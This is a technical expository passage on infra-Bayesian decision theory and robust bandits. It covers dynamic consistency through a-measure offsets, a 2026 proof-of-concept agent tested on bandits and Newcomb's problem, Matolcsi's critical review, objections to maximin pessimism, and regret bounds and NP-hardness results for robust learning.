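Let $L$ be 1 on the histories that agree with the observation and 0 on all others, and let $g$ be the payoff that the agent collects under its plan. The update is then

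$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b+\lambda\,\mu((1-L)g)\big)$$

The distribution keeps only the part that agrees with the observation, and the average payoff of the eliminated part moves into the offset.

Both environments start with $\lambda=1$ and $b=0$. Tails has probability one half, and the agent plans to say "tails" if it comes up, which would earn 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. After heads, $\lambda$ is 0.5 in both environments, and $b$ is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is now worth $0.5\times1+0.5=1$ in COPY and $0.5\times0+0.25=0.25$ in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.25. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5, and the agent says "tails" as it had planned.

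These four values match those in the top two rows of the table because, in each environment, the updated value of an action equals the value that the whole plan had before the toss. The minimum over environments is therefore also unchanged, and the ranking can't flip. Decision theorists call this property dynamic consistency. An ordinary Bayesian can ignore offsets because it has only one distribution, so the same constant is added to every option. With several distributions, the offsets differ and can change which distribution is the worst.

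A final step rescales everything so that a payoff of 0 everywhere is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere is worth 1. In the example, this means subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.5. Saying "heads" is then worth 0 and saying "tails" 0.5, so their order is unchanged. The rule also works for randomised plans. If the agent may randomise, its best plan is to say "tails" on tails and, on heads, to say "tails" three times out of four. This plan guarantees 0.625, and it is still the agent's best choice after the update.

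This consistency requires extra computation, because to find the offset the agent has to work out what it would have done, and what reward it would have received, in situations that never arose. For one coin toss, that takes one multiplication. After 20 yes-or-no observations, there are about a million possible histories, and a program without a shortcut would have to evaluate its plan on nearly all of them.

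### The 2026 implementation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues describe a working program that they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. They wrote it through SPAR, a research programme that pairs mentors with newer researchers, and published the code. Earlier work on infra-Bayesianism had mostly produced definitions and theorems. Kosoy has called infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning a desideratum rather than a concrete algorithm, and she has declined to speculate publicly about heuristic versions because she thinks such ideas could be dangerous to spread.

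The agent's beliefs form an infradistribution, which in this program is a set of a-measures that the agent judges by the worst case. The set is usually infinite, but most of its members can never be the worst. If two a-measures have the same distribution and offsets of 0.2 and 0.5, the one with 0.5 is never the worst. An a-measure that is a weighted average of two others can also be ignored, since its value always lies between theirs. For example, in the interval from 0.3 to 0.9, the midpoint 0.6 is never the worst case, whichever way the agent bets. So the program stores only the corners of the set, which Aryal and colleagues call extremal minimal points. The update maps straight lines to straight lines and so creates no new corners, which means the program only needs to update the ones it has.

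For each type of problem, a "world model" supplies a compact way to write down distributions over histories. In a Bernoulli bandit, a choice between arms that each pay 1 or 0, the order of past results doesn't matter. The program keeps two integers per arm, the number of pulls $N$ and the number of rewards $R$, along with a list of candidate reward probabilities $p_i$ and their weights $c_i$. The probability of the history is then

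$$\sum_i c_i\,(1-p_i)^{N-R}\,p_i^{R}$$

With candidate reward probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 at equal weights, seven rewards in ten pulls make 0.7 about 30 times as likely as 0.3. The program does not have to list the $2^{10}$ possible sequences. The other world model, for problems with a predictor, contains the entire reward table and the predictor's accuracy.

At every step, the program computes the worst case over the stored a-measures for each policy in a fixed list, which includes randomised policies. It picks the policy with the best worst case, draws an action from it and updates its beliefs on what it observes.

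As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the program a single a-measure containing the same candidate probabilities that an ordinary Bayesian agent used. On four two-armed bandits with matched random seeds, the two agents' regret curves were identical, as the theory predicts.

**Knightian uncertainty.** An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism chooses the reward probabilities afresh at each step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The worst allowed case is 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, so the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2. Its expected reward is at most 0.3 per step below the better arm's, when arm 1 is at 0.7 and arm 2 at 0.4. A Bayesian whose prior favours arm 1 can fall 0.5 behind, when arm 1 is at 0.3 and arm 2 at 0.8.

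This is a weak test of Bayesian reasoning because the classical agents had priors concentrated entirely on one corner of the allowed region. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would have recommended arm 2 too. The result also depends on the intervals. With the actions A and B above, the maximin agent has the larger worst-case regret, 0.4 against 0.2, because it maximizes worst-case reward rather than minimizing worst-case regret. Aryal and colleagues point out that the infra-Bayesian agent's regret can also grow in proportion to time here, but they measure regret against the arm that was actually better. Kosoy's benchmark for a credal set is the best reward that the hypothesis guarantees, which is 0.4 per step, and on average the agent never earns less than that.

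In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds \$1. The opaque box holds \$10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Once the boxes are filled, taking both always earns \$1 more, but agents that the predictor expects to take one box tend to leave with more money. In this version the predictor reads the agent's policy and has accuracy $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.9$, taking one box earns \$9 on average and taking both earns \$2. The two are equal at $\alpha=0.55$. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program chose the better policy at every accuracy, taking one box above 0.55 and both below. Aryal and colleagues also report optimal behaviour on several related puzzles, some of which require a randomised policy.

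An agent that follows causal decision theory, which counts only an action's effects, takes both boxes and does worse. Evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the prediction, also recommends one box, so the program earns no more reward on this puzzle than an evidential agent would. Aryal and colleagues argue that the program chooses one box for the right reason. But they also gave it the whole structure of the game, so it had nothing to learn.

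Critics have made a similar complaint about the theory. In the 2020 version, Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy encode a predictor as a set of environments, each with one prediction built in, and add a rule that an agent who contradicts the prediction gets infinite reward ("Nirvana"). Murphy, who minimises reward, then always picks an environment whose prediction is correct. One reader objected that this only returns what the modeller put in, since the modeller adds the unwanted cases with infinite value just so that the minimum will ignore them. Kosoy answered that a newer formulation doesn't need the trick, because it assigns those cases no probability at all. Her main reply was that the puzzles matter as tests of learning. Ordinary reinforcement learners can fail to reach the best reward in repeated games like Newcomb's, while an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it, provided that the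 outcome doesn't depend on what the agent would do after an observation that never occurs. The SPAR experiment doesn't test this claim about learning.

**The trap bandit.** The agent does learn in this experiment. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of $-1000$ on each pull. The published regrets fit a chance of 1% and runs of 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is which, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents give the risky world a prior probability of either 0.99 or 0.01, and choose arms greedily or by Thompson sampling.

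| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian, prior 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling, prior 0.99 | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling, prior 0.01 | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
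| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 0.01 | Greedy Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | Thompson sampling, prior 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

Each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to expected regret, so in the risky worlds the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled it once. For either arm, the worst case is the risky world, where the arm that gives rewards more often is the dangerous one. The agent therefore works out which arm gives rewards less often and stays with it. It also does this in a safe world, where it loses 0.4 on each of 99 pulls, for the total of 39.6 in the table.

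When the Bayesian agent's prior matched the actual risk, it did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in the risky worlds, and its median regret was about a hundred times lower in the mostly safe ones. The rare disasters don't close that gap, because the greedy Bayesian loses about 600 in the 1% of runs where the world is risky, which adds only about 6 to its average regret.

The infra-Bayesian agent beats a Bayesian agent only when the Bayesian gave danger a very low probability and the world was risky. A fairly small change to the Bayesian's prior would have fixed that. If $\alpha$ is the agent's probability that the world is risky, the higher-reward arm has an expected reward of $0.7-10\alpha$ per pull and the other arm 0.3, so a Bayesian that knows which arm is which avoids the trap as soon as $\alpha$ exceeds 0.04. The case for Knightian uncertainty is that a designer may have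 no way to tell whether $\alpha$ should be 0.01 or 0.05, but in this bandit choosing 0.05 would have given almost the same caution.

### How the cost grows

All of these problems are "stateless", meaning an action never changes the situation the agent faces next. Aryal and colleagues list the other limits: a finite number of outcomes, small sets of hypotheses, and no function approximation (such as a neural network in place of an explicit table). They say work on multi-step decisions has begun.

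They give no figures for running time or memory, but the design allows a rough estimate. The work at each step is proportional to the number of candidate policies times the number of stored a-measures. If the program lists randomised policies in steps of 10%, there are 11 policies for a single state with two actions and 92,378 with ten. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With two actions, there are $11^3=1{,}331$ policies for the three-state greenhouse and about $10^{52}$ for 50 states.

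The list of a-measures can grow even faster. Suppose an agent plays action A repeatedly, and on each round $p$ may be anything between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the history so far. Each corner corresponds to Murphy choosing one end of the interval for every possible history. Three rounds give 7 histories and $2^7=128$ corners, while ten rounds give 1,023 histories and about $10^{308}$ corners. An ordinary prior over several credal sets has a similar effect, since mixing 20 hypotheses with two corners each gives up to about a million combinations.

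Some of this growth comes from the choice of representation. For a weighted mixture, a program can take the minimum within each hypothesis and average the results, which needs 40 numbers instead of a million. For the repeated game, it can store the two ends of the interval and work backwards from the last round, taking the worse end each time. These shortcuts evaluate beliefs the agent already has. Whether an agent can also learn quickly with credal sets depends on the kind of hypotheses. Mathematicians have proved that it can for some robust bandits.

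### The 2023 critical review

David Matolcsi came to infra-Bayesianism from pure mathematics and spent three and a half months on a fellowship with Kosoy as his mentor. His *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*, which LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* index dates to 28 February 2023, came out of that fellowship. Before anyone had written the program, a reader asked him whether the theory was computationally tractable. He replied that he had no idea but doubted it, and that Kosoy hoped for feasible approximations, though there had been little research on the matter because more basic questions were still open.

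In his review, Matolcsi says he expected the long formal development to solve a large part of the problems that motivated it. Instead he found many definitions and conjectures, but very few properties proved for infra-Bayesian agents and not for AIXI. The theory doesn't address the drawbacks of a very general prior, and irreversible mistakes would need a separate theory. He thinks it handles Newcomb's problem well and improves on classical learning theory when the true environment is missing from the hypothesis class, though he can't tell by how much. He advises newcomers to work on the problems in their own way for a while before they read the theory. He doesn't blame Kosoy for the shortage of results, since the problems are hard and basically only two people had worked on them for a few years.

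Kosoy replied that algorithms with reasonably good infra-Bayesian regret bounds already existed for some natural classes of hypotheses, citing work by Tian and colleagues and her own forthcoming paper on bandits. She conceded that nobody had yet proposed one for environments with hidden states, but thought it very likely that one exists. The SPAR program does little to answer the complaint about missing results, because its problems are so small that a Bayesian agent with a sensible prior does as well as an infra-Bayesian one on most of them.

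Matolcsi's deeper doubt is whether real AI systems will be close enough to any ideal agent for the theory to apply. Reasoning from an ideal agent works for chess. Nobody understands a champion's brain or a chess network in detail, but both roughly approximate perfect play, so one can predict that neither will fall for a beginner's trap. Napoleon also had goals and changed his mind in response to evidence, but Matolcsi thinks a better theory of ideal agents would not have helped the British generals who fought him or a teacher trying to raise him to be peaceful. He expects the first very powerful AI to be a collection of heuristics, as Napoleon was. The comparison applies less to an AI that engineers build from the theory, which is what Kosoy wants. Matolcsi recognises this, but he expects opaque training methods to produce very powerful AI sooner.

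Matolcsi's strongest criticism is of infra-Bayesian physicalism, the extension in which hypotheses describe which computations the universe runs. In that theory an agent can't assign negative value to any computation, so it can't regard anything as worse than non-existence. In Matolcsi's example, such an agent would accept an eternity of torture for others in exchange for an ice cream. Kosoy agrees that the problem is serious. Her best answer at the time was that in a finite universe, a region used for suffering can't be used for something good, which Matolcsi thought too weak to rely on. He later argued that ordinary infra-Bayesianism has the same consequence under one fairly natural assumption. In April 2025 Marcus Ogren published a proposal for a version without this restriction.

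### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

People also object to the maximin rule itself. Most people who can't predict something don't assume that it will turn out as badly as possible, and an agent that does will pass up good opportunities. For example, a maximin agent offered an even bet on whether A will pay refuses both sides. In the worst case, betting on A wins 1 with probability 0.3 and loses 1 otherwise, an average of $-0.4$, and betting against A averages $-0.8$. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would bet on A. Matolcsi defends this refusal, arguing that people often refuse such bets too, and that an agent that refuses both sides can't be led into a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

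Defenders answer the general objection by saying that the worst case is only a lower bound on performance. Diffractor and Vanessa note that an agent will do better than its guarantee when it isn't facing an adversary. This barely applies to the choice between A and B, since B yields 0.5 on average whatever $p$ is. In the mostly safe trap bandit, the agent easily beat its guarantee but still did about a hundred times worse than the Bayesian.

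How pessimistic the agent is depends on its hypotheses. Suppose its class contains both "A pays with probability between 0.3 and 0.9" and "A pays with probability between 0.6 and 0.9". If the narrower one is true, a learner with a regret bound for both must eventually earn close to 0.6 per round, which it can only do by choosing A. The learner still has to try A to find out. With equal weights on the two hypotheses, A is worth $0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.6=0.45$, so an agent that always takes the best-looking action stays with B and never learns anything about A. A looks better only if the narrower hypothesis has a weight above two thirds. The infra-Bayesian agent in the trap bandit also chose greedily, and it had no narrower hypothesis that could have made it less pessimistic.

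Matolcsi, presenting Kosoy's side, adds that the perfect Bayesian in these comparisons isn't available, because nobody has hypotheses that describe the world completely. He isn't convinced that infra-Bayesian hypotheses avoid this problem. If a hypothesis leaves out too much, its worst case is so bad that the agent does nothing useful, and he suspects that these hypotheses would also have to be infeasibly detailed for the agent to work well.

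Other rules for choosing under Knightian uncertainty are less pessimistic, and one reader of the theory suggested studying them alongside maximin. Hurwicz's rule puts some weight on the best case as well as the worst. With a weight $w$ on the worst, A is worth $0.3w+0.9(1-w)$, which beats B whenever $w$ is below two thirds. Savage's minimax regret rule picks the action whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. It also picks A, since the largest shortfall is 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B. In the trap bandit, Savage's rule makes the same choice as maximin, because the shortfall can reach 9.6 from pulling the trapped arm but at most 0.4 from avoiding it. Maximin's caution is useful when the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains, but it gives up a lot when they are similar in size.

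## Which robust learning problems have a fast algorithm?

The program in the trap bandit searched a short, fixed list of policies. An agent with more choices needs an algorithm that doesn't list them all, and whether one exists depends on the shape of the agent's hypotheses. The clearest answers so far are about robust bandits. In these problems, the agent chooses repeatedly, its actions never change the situation it faces next, and each hypothesis gives a credal set over outcomes for every action.

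### The game

A learner and an adversary play $T$ rounds. Both know the possible actions and outcomes, the hypothesis class, and the reward $r(x,y)$ for each action $x$ and outcome $y$. Before the start, the adversary secretly picks a hypothesis $h^*$ from the class. Each round then has four steps:

1. The learner picks an action $x_t$.
2. The adversary picks any distribution $P_t$ from the credal set $h^*(x_t)$.
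3. Chance draws an outcome $y_t$ from $P_t$, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives the reward $r(x_t,y_t)$.

The adversary may pick a different distribution in every round and may react to what the learner did earlier. The guaranteed value of an action is its lower expectation under the true hypothesis, and $V^*$ is the highest of these values:

$$v^*(x)=\min_{P\in h^*(x)}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)],\qquad V^*=\max_x v^*(x)$$

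As before, the regret is the best guaranteed total minus what the learner earned:

$$R_T=T\,V^*-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,y_t)\right]$$

Against a lenient adversary the learner may earn more than $V^*$ per round, and its regret is then negative.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), the thesis that introduced the game under its older name, gives an example. A city sets its traffic lights every day. One road leads from a residential district to the beach, another leads from the district to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but where they go depends on the weather and the films. Each hypothesis specifies that average and the average traffic on the crossing road, but not the split between beach and cinema. The reward is minus the total time drivers spend at red lights.

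Suppose a full cycle of each light takes 60 seconds, the residents make 0.6 units of trips a day, and the crossing road carries 0.3 units. If a light is red for $b$ seconds, a driver meets it on red with probability $b/60$ and then waits $b/2$ seconds on average. In the worst case, all the residents drive towards whichever light keeps them waiting longer. Giving them 30 seconds of red at both crossings minimizes the worst-case total wait, at 9. If the city knew everyone was going to the beach, it could reduce the total to about 6, but regret doesn't include that difference.

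Standard bandit theory doesn't fit this problem. A stochastic bandit has a fixed reward distribution for each action, but here the weather changes that distribution. An adversarial bandit lets rewards change over time, but with infinitely many actions it needs the reward to depend on the action in some regular way. This condition could fail here, because drivers may abruptly change their route when a red light passes a certain length.

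### Regret without a limit on computing time

Kosoy worked out how fast regret has to grow when computation is free, for hypotheses that consist of linear equations about the average outcome. Her algorithm, IUCB, is optimistic like UCRL2. Among the hypotheses that still fit the data, it picks the one with the highest guarantee. It repeats that hypothesis's best action until the average outcome is precise enough to rule out a large part of the remaining hypotheses, then chooses again. Apart from a term that hardly grows with $T$, its regret satisfies

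$$R_T\;\le\;\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\rho}{\sigma}\,Z^{2}\,W^{5/6}\sqrt{T}\right)$$

where $Z$ is the number of parameters in a hypothesis and $W$ the number of equations. The margin $\sigma$ is at most 1 and measures how sharply the equations cut through the set of outcomes. The factor $\rho$ resembles a condition number: it is large when a small error in the estimated hypothesis can become a large error in its predictions. She also proved that no algorithm can avoid depending on $\sigma$ and $\rho$ altogether. If the best action is clearly separated from the others, in a sense that she defines, IUCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$. For a repeated game with unknown payoffs, though, that bound contains the number of cells in the payoff table to the power 17/3, which is about 2,600 for a two-by-two table and 200 billion for a ten-by-ten one.

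The restriction to equations excludes hypotheses such as that an action is rewarded with probability between 0.3 and 0.9, which is a pair of inequalities. Kosoy studied a family of hypotheses whose limiting case is the inequality that the average outcome lies on one side of a plane. For this family, the regret of any learner over $T$ rounds grows at least as fast as $T^{(d-3)/(d-1)}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the actions. In 21 dimensions the exponent is 0.9, and an expected regret of about 46,000 in a million rounds is unavoidable.

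A learner that observes more can often replace an inequality with equations. For example, a greenhouse controller may see whether the roof was open. It can then consider the hypothesis that the soil dries with probability 0.6 under an open roof and 0.2 under a shut one, while the adversary chooses whether the roof is open. These are two linear equations about the joint probabilities of roof and soil, and they imply that the overall chance of drying is between 0.2 and 0.6. For hypotheses like this, which fix some conditional probabilities and leave others free, $\sigma$ has its best possible value of 1.

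*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the theory beyond bandits. A decision can be a whole policy for an episode of many steps, and the outcome is everything that happens in the episode. This covers robust MDPs, in which each state and action has a credal set over next states. One example is a household robot that can predict objects with ordinary probabilities but can describe people's behaviour only by a set of distributions.

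Appel and Kosoy's algorithm keeps a running estimate of how the environment responds to each decision. It then randomises over decisions so that, whichever hypothesis is true, either the learner loses little or the outcome is likely to reveal the error in its estimate. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how good this trade-off can be, and it determines which hypothesis classes have a learner whose regret grows as $T$ to a power below one. For the linear bandits above, Appel and Kosoy reduce the factor $Z^2$ to $Z$. For robust MDPs with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $L$ steps, their bound over $T$ episodes is $\tilde O(L\sqrt{S^3AT})$, while the earlier one was $\tilde O(L^2(SAT^2)^{1/3})$. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, the new bound is smaller after about a billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

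They compare the learner with the best guarantee because an earlier theorem gives a family of robust MDPs where regret against the best policy in hindsight is exponential in the length of the episode.

Neither of these results makes the computation feasible. Kosoy's thesis leaves computing time out of its analysis, and IUCB has to search all the remaining hypotheses and, for each one, all the actions. Appel and Kosoy state that their algorithm is not efficient. For robust MDPs, a polynomial-time learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$ exists if the learner can see which move the adversary made. It is not known whether one exists otherwise. Appel and Kosoy consider it unnatural to assume that the learner can see this move, which in the robot's case would be whatever determined the people's behaviour.

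### What counts as efficient

Kosoy and Pathak call a learner efficient if its running time is polynomial in $T$ and in the length $n$ of the problem's description, and its regret is at most a polynomial in $n$ times $T^{1-\alpha}$ for some fixed $\alpha>0$. The weaker condition that the average loss shrinks to zero would be useless because of a delaying trick named after Pitt.

Suppose the only known way to solve a problem of length $n$ takes $2^n$ steps of computation. A learner can play an arbitrary action for the first $2^n$ rounds, do one step of the computation in each, and play well afterwards. Its running time is proportional to $T$, and its average loss tends to zero because the delay is fixed for a given $n$. But the delay is about 1.1 trillion rounds for $n = 40$, and about a trillion times longer for $n = 80$. The condition with $T^{1-\alpha}$ excludes this learner, because by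 the end of the delay it has lost about $2^n$, and the condition allows only a polynomial in $n$ times $2^{(1-\alpha)n}$.

### Actions and outcomes in balls

The class for which Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner has a simple geometry. An action is a point $x$ in a ball of any dimension, an outcome is a point $y$ in another ball, and the reward is linear, $r(x,y)=a\cdot x+b\cdot y$. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations

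$$Cy+Bx+d=0$$

that the average outcome has to satisfy. The adversary can choose any distribution over the ball whose average satisfies them.

Suppose the greenhouse controller sets a dial $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ each morning. In the evening it measures the humidity $y_1$ and the temperature $y_2$, both as deviations from normal, on a scale that keeps the point $(y_1,y_2)$ inside a disc of radius 1. The reward is $y_1+0.5\,y_2$. The true hypothesis is that the average humidity is 0.6 times the dial setting, and it doesn't constrain the temperature. With the dial at 1, the average humidity is 0.6, so the average temperature can be anywhere between $-0.8$ and $0.8$ within the disc. The guaranteed reward is $0.6-0.4=0.2$. With the dial at 0 it is $-0.5$, and at $-1$ it is $-1$, so the best guarantee is 0.2.

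The equations also must not cut through the ball of outcomes at too shallow an angle. The margin $\sigma$ is the sine of the smallest such angle, which is 0.8 in the example. If the factor were 1 instead of 0.6, the line of allowed averages at $x=1$ would touch the disc at a single point, where the temperature is 0. With a factor of 0.999, the temperature could fall to $-0.045$. A tiny error in the factor would then cause a much larger error in the guarantee, so the learner would need a lot of data to get it right.

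### A learner that plays in blocks

One can write each observation as a list of numbers $(1,x,y_1,y_2)$. The lists that satisfy $y_1=0.6x$ form a three-dimensional subspace of a four-dimensional space, and learning the hypothesis means learning that subspace.

Suppose for now that the controller could see average outcomes without noise. It starts with the dial at 0 and sees a humidity of 0 and a temperature of 0.2. This tells it nothing about other settings, so it tries the dial at 1 and sees a humidity of 0.6 and a temperature of 0.3. These two observations span a plane, which contains exactly one possible outcome for each setting. The predicted reward is highest at $x=1$, where it is 0.75, so the controller stays there. If the weather never changes, the controller never finds out that the temperature can vary, but this doesn't lower its reward. If a cold spell brings the temperature down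 to $-0.8$, the new observation lies outside the plane and supplies the missing third direction. The controller now knows the whole subspace, and the best guarantee is still at $x=1$.

Real observations scatter around their average, and a stray reading could add a false direction. The learner therefore plays the same action for a block of $n$ rounds and averages the outcomes, which reduces the error to about $1/\sqrt n$. It stores what it knows as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that is long in the directions it has observed and about $1/\sqrt n$ thick in the others. In each block it does the following:

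1. If some action has no outcome inside the ellipsoid, it plays that action, because it knows nothing about it.
2. Otherwise, it works out the lowest reward that each action can have inside the ellipsoid, and plays the action for which this is highest.
3. At the end of the block, if the average outcome lies outside the ellipsoid, it stretches the ellipsoid towards that outcome. If not, it leaves the ellipsoid alone.

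Every outcome in the ellipsoid nearly satisfies the true equations, to within about $1/\sqrt n$. The estimates in step 2 are therefore optimistic: they can't fall much below the true guarantees, though they may be far above them. When the average outcome lies inside the ellipsoid, the learner has earned at least its optimistic estimate, so it has lost at most about $1/\sqrt n$ per round. When the average lies outside, the learner may have lost a lot throughout the block, but each such block more than doubles the determinant of the matrix that describes the ellipsoid, and this can happen only about $\log n$ times. The total regret is about

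$$n\log n+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}$$

and with $n=T^{2/3}$ it grows as $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

### A learner with a penalty

The block learner wastes time when an action turns out badly, because it finishes the block even if the first few outcomes are far outside the ellipsoid. Kosoy and Pathak's better learner, which they found with the help of an AI system, ends a block as soon as the evidence warrants it.

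Instead of ignoring outcomes outside the ellipsoid, it gives every outcome a penalty $p(x,y)$ for being unfamiliar. The penalty is 1 on the surface of the ellipsoid, 4 at twice that distance from the centre, and so on. Each action gets the score

$$U(x)=\min_{y}\,\big[\,r(x,y)+\lambda\,p(x,y)\,\big]$$

and the learner plays the action with the highest score. An outcome with a low reward lowers the score only if it is familiar enough to be plausible. Kosoy and Pathak prove that, with high probability, the chosen action satisfies

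$$V^*-r(x,y)\;\le\;\lambda\,p(x,y)+\tilde O(1/\lambda)\qquad\text{for every outcome }y$$

so whenever the reward falls well short of $V^*$, the outcome must be unfamiliar. The learner can calculate the penalty, which means it can track its own possible loss without knowing $V^*$. After each round of a block it computes the penalty of the average outcome so far and multiplies it by the number of rounds played. When the product reaches 1, the block ends and the learner stretches the ellipsoid, giving the average more weight the longer the block lasted. A penalty of 0.5 ends the block after two rounds, and a penalty of 0.0001 lets it run for 10,000.

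The regret over a block of $n$ rounds is at most about $\lambda+n/\lambda$. The number of blocks grows as $\log T$, so the total regret is at most about $\lambda\log T+T/\lambda$. Setting $\lambda=\sqrt T$ makes this grow as $\sqrt T$, up to a logarithmic factor. No learner can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and have a lower bound of order $\sqrt T$.

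Without constants and logarithms, the two rates compare as follows:

| Learner | Regret grows as | Loss after a million rounds | Rounds until the average loss is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 | 1 billion |
| Penalty | $\sqrt T$ | 1,000 | 1 million |

The proved constants are much worse. For the greenhouse dial, with a hypothesis class whose margin is at least 1/2, the full bound for the penalty learner becomes informative only after more than a trillion rounds. The bound is probably loose for the same reason as UCRL2's, but Kosoy and Pathak report no experiments that could confirm this.

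### How the learner finds its action

Both learners have to find the highest-scoring of infinitely many actions, where an action's score is the minimum of a function over outcomes. This minimum is easy to find for one action, because the function has only one local minimum, but finding it for every action is impossible.

Duality turns the minimum into a maximum. One can write down a family of simple lower bounds on the minimum, one for each value of an auxiliary vector $z$. For these problems the best of the lower bounds equals the minimum exactly. The penalty learner's score becomes

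$$U(x)=a\cdot x+\max_{z}\left[z_0+z_X\cdot x-\lVert b+z_D\rVert-\frac{z^{\top}Vz}{4\lambda}\right]$$

where $z_0$, $z_X$ and $z_D$ are the parts of $z$ that go with the entries $1$, $x$ and $y$, and $V$ is the matrix that describes the ellipsoid. The learner can now search for $x$ and $z$ together in one maximisation.

In this maximisation, the term $z_X\cdot x$ multiplies two unknowns, so the function may have several peaks, and an algorithm that only climbs uphill can stop at the wrong one. A theorem by Bienstock gives a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within any chosen error $\varepsilon$ of the best value when the objective is quadratic and there is a fixed number of quadratic constraints, at least one of which is a bounded ellipsoid. The theorem applies to the penalty learner's problem, which has six constraints however many dimensions the actions and outcomes have. A ball needs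 only one quadratic constraint in any dimension, whereas a cube in 50 dimensions needs 50.

Bienstock's algorithm gives only an approximate answer, but its running time grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so extra precision takes little extra computation. Kosoy and Pathak have the learner find an action whose score is within $1/T$ of the best. Over $T$ rounds this adds at most 1 to the regret, and doubling the number of rounds requires about one more binary digit of precision. By contrast, the faster planner considered earlier lost a fixed amount per step, so its total loss kept growing. The block learner can't test exactly whether an action has an outcome inside the ellipsoid, so it scores the actions using an ellipsoid of twice the size. This doubles one term of its regret bound but leaves the rate unchanged.

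The penalty learner runs the solver only once per block, or at most about 80 times in a million rounds for the greenhouse dial. Between runs it only updates an average and checks the penalty. Kosoy and Pathak prove that each run takes polynomial time but don't work out the polynomial's degree, so their proof doesn't show how long a run takes in practice.

### Small changes that make the problem NP-hard

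When there are few actions, robust bandits are easy whatever shape the credal sets have, even for the inequality hypotheses that IUCB can't handle. Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, keeps a weight for each action and picks actions at random, favouring those that have given high rewards. Its total reward is nearly that of the best single action in hindsight. That action would have done at least as well as the one with the best guarantee, which would have averaged at least $V^*$. With ten actions, the regret after a million rounds is about 3,200, ignoring logarithmic factors. A simplex of actions (a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions) is just as easy, because each point is a mixture of the corners and the learner can run Exp3 on the corners. A 50-dimensional simplex has only 51 corners.

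Most of Kosoy and Pathak's hardness results are about planning, in which the learner already knows the true hypothesis. They carry over to learning because a fast learner can be used as a fast planner. To find a good action for a known hypothesis, one can run the learner in a simulation, always return an outcome that is worst or nearly worst for it under that hypothesis, and pick the action from a random round. If the learner's regret is at most $100\sqrt T$, the actions from the first $10^8$ rounds fall short of the best guarantee by only 0.01 on average.

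**A polytope of actions.** A polytope is a shape with flat faces, such as a cube. Kosoy and Pathak show that a cube of actions makes planning NP-hard by translating a known hard problem, MAX-CUT, into a bandit. In MAX-CUT, one has a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and has to split the points into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. If three points are all joined to one another, the best split separates one point from the other two and cuts two of the three lines. The translation of a network with $m$ lines works like this:

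1. An action gives each point $i$ a number $x_i$ between $-1$ and $1$.
2. An outcome has one coordinate for each line and one extra coordinate $s$, and it lies in a ball of radius 1.
3. Under the true hypothesis, the coordinate for the line between points $i$ and $j$ averages $\gamma(x_i-x_j)$, with $\gamma=1/(4m)$. The hypothesis puts no other limit on $s$.
4. The reward is $s$.

The adversary makes $s$ as low as the ball allows, so the guaranteed reward is

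$$v(x)=-\sqrt{1-\gamma^2\sum_{\text{lines }ij}(x_i-x_j)^2}$$

Larger differences along the lines leave the adversary less room. Moving any one number to $-1$ or $1$, whichever is better, never reduces the sum, so some best action consists only of $-1$s and $1$s. It splits the points into two groups, and each line between the groups adds 4 to the sum while every other line adds 0. Finding such an action therefore means cutting as many lines as possible, which is the MAX-CUT problem. For the three points, the best action guarantees about $-0.972$, and an action that cuts no lines guarantees $-1$.

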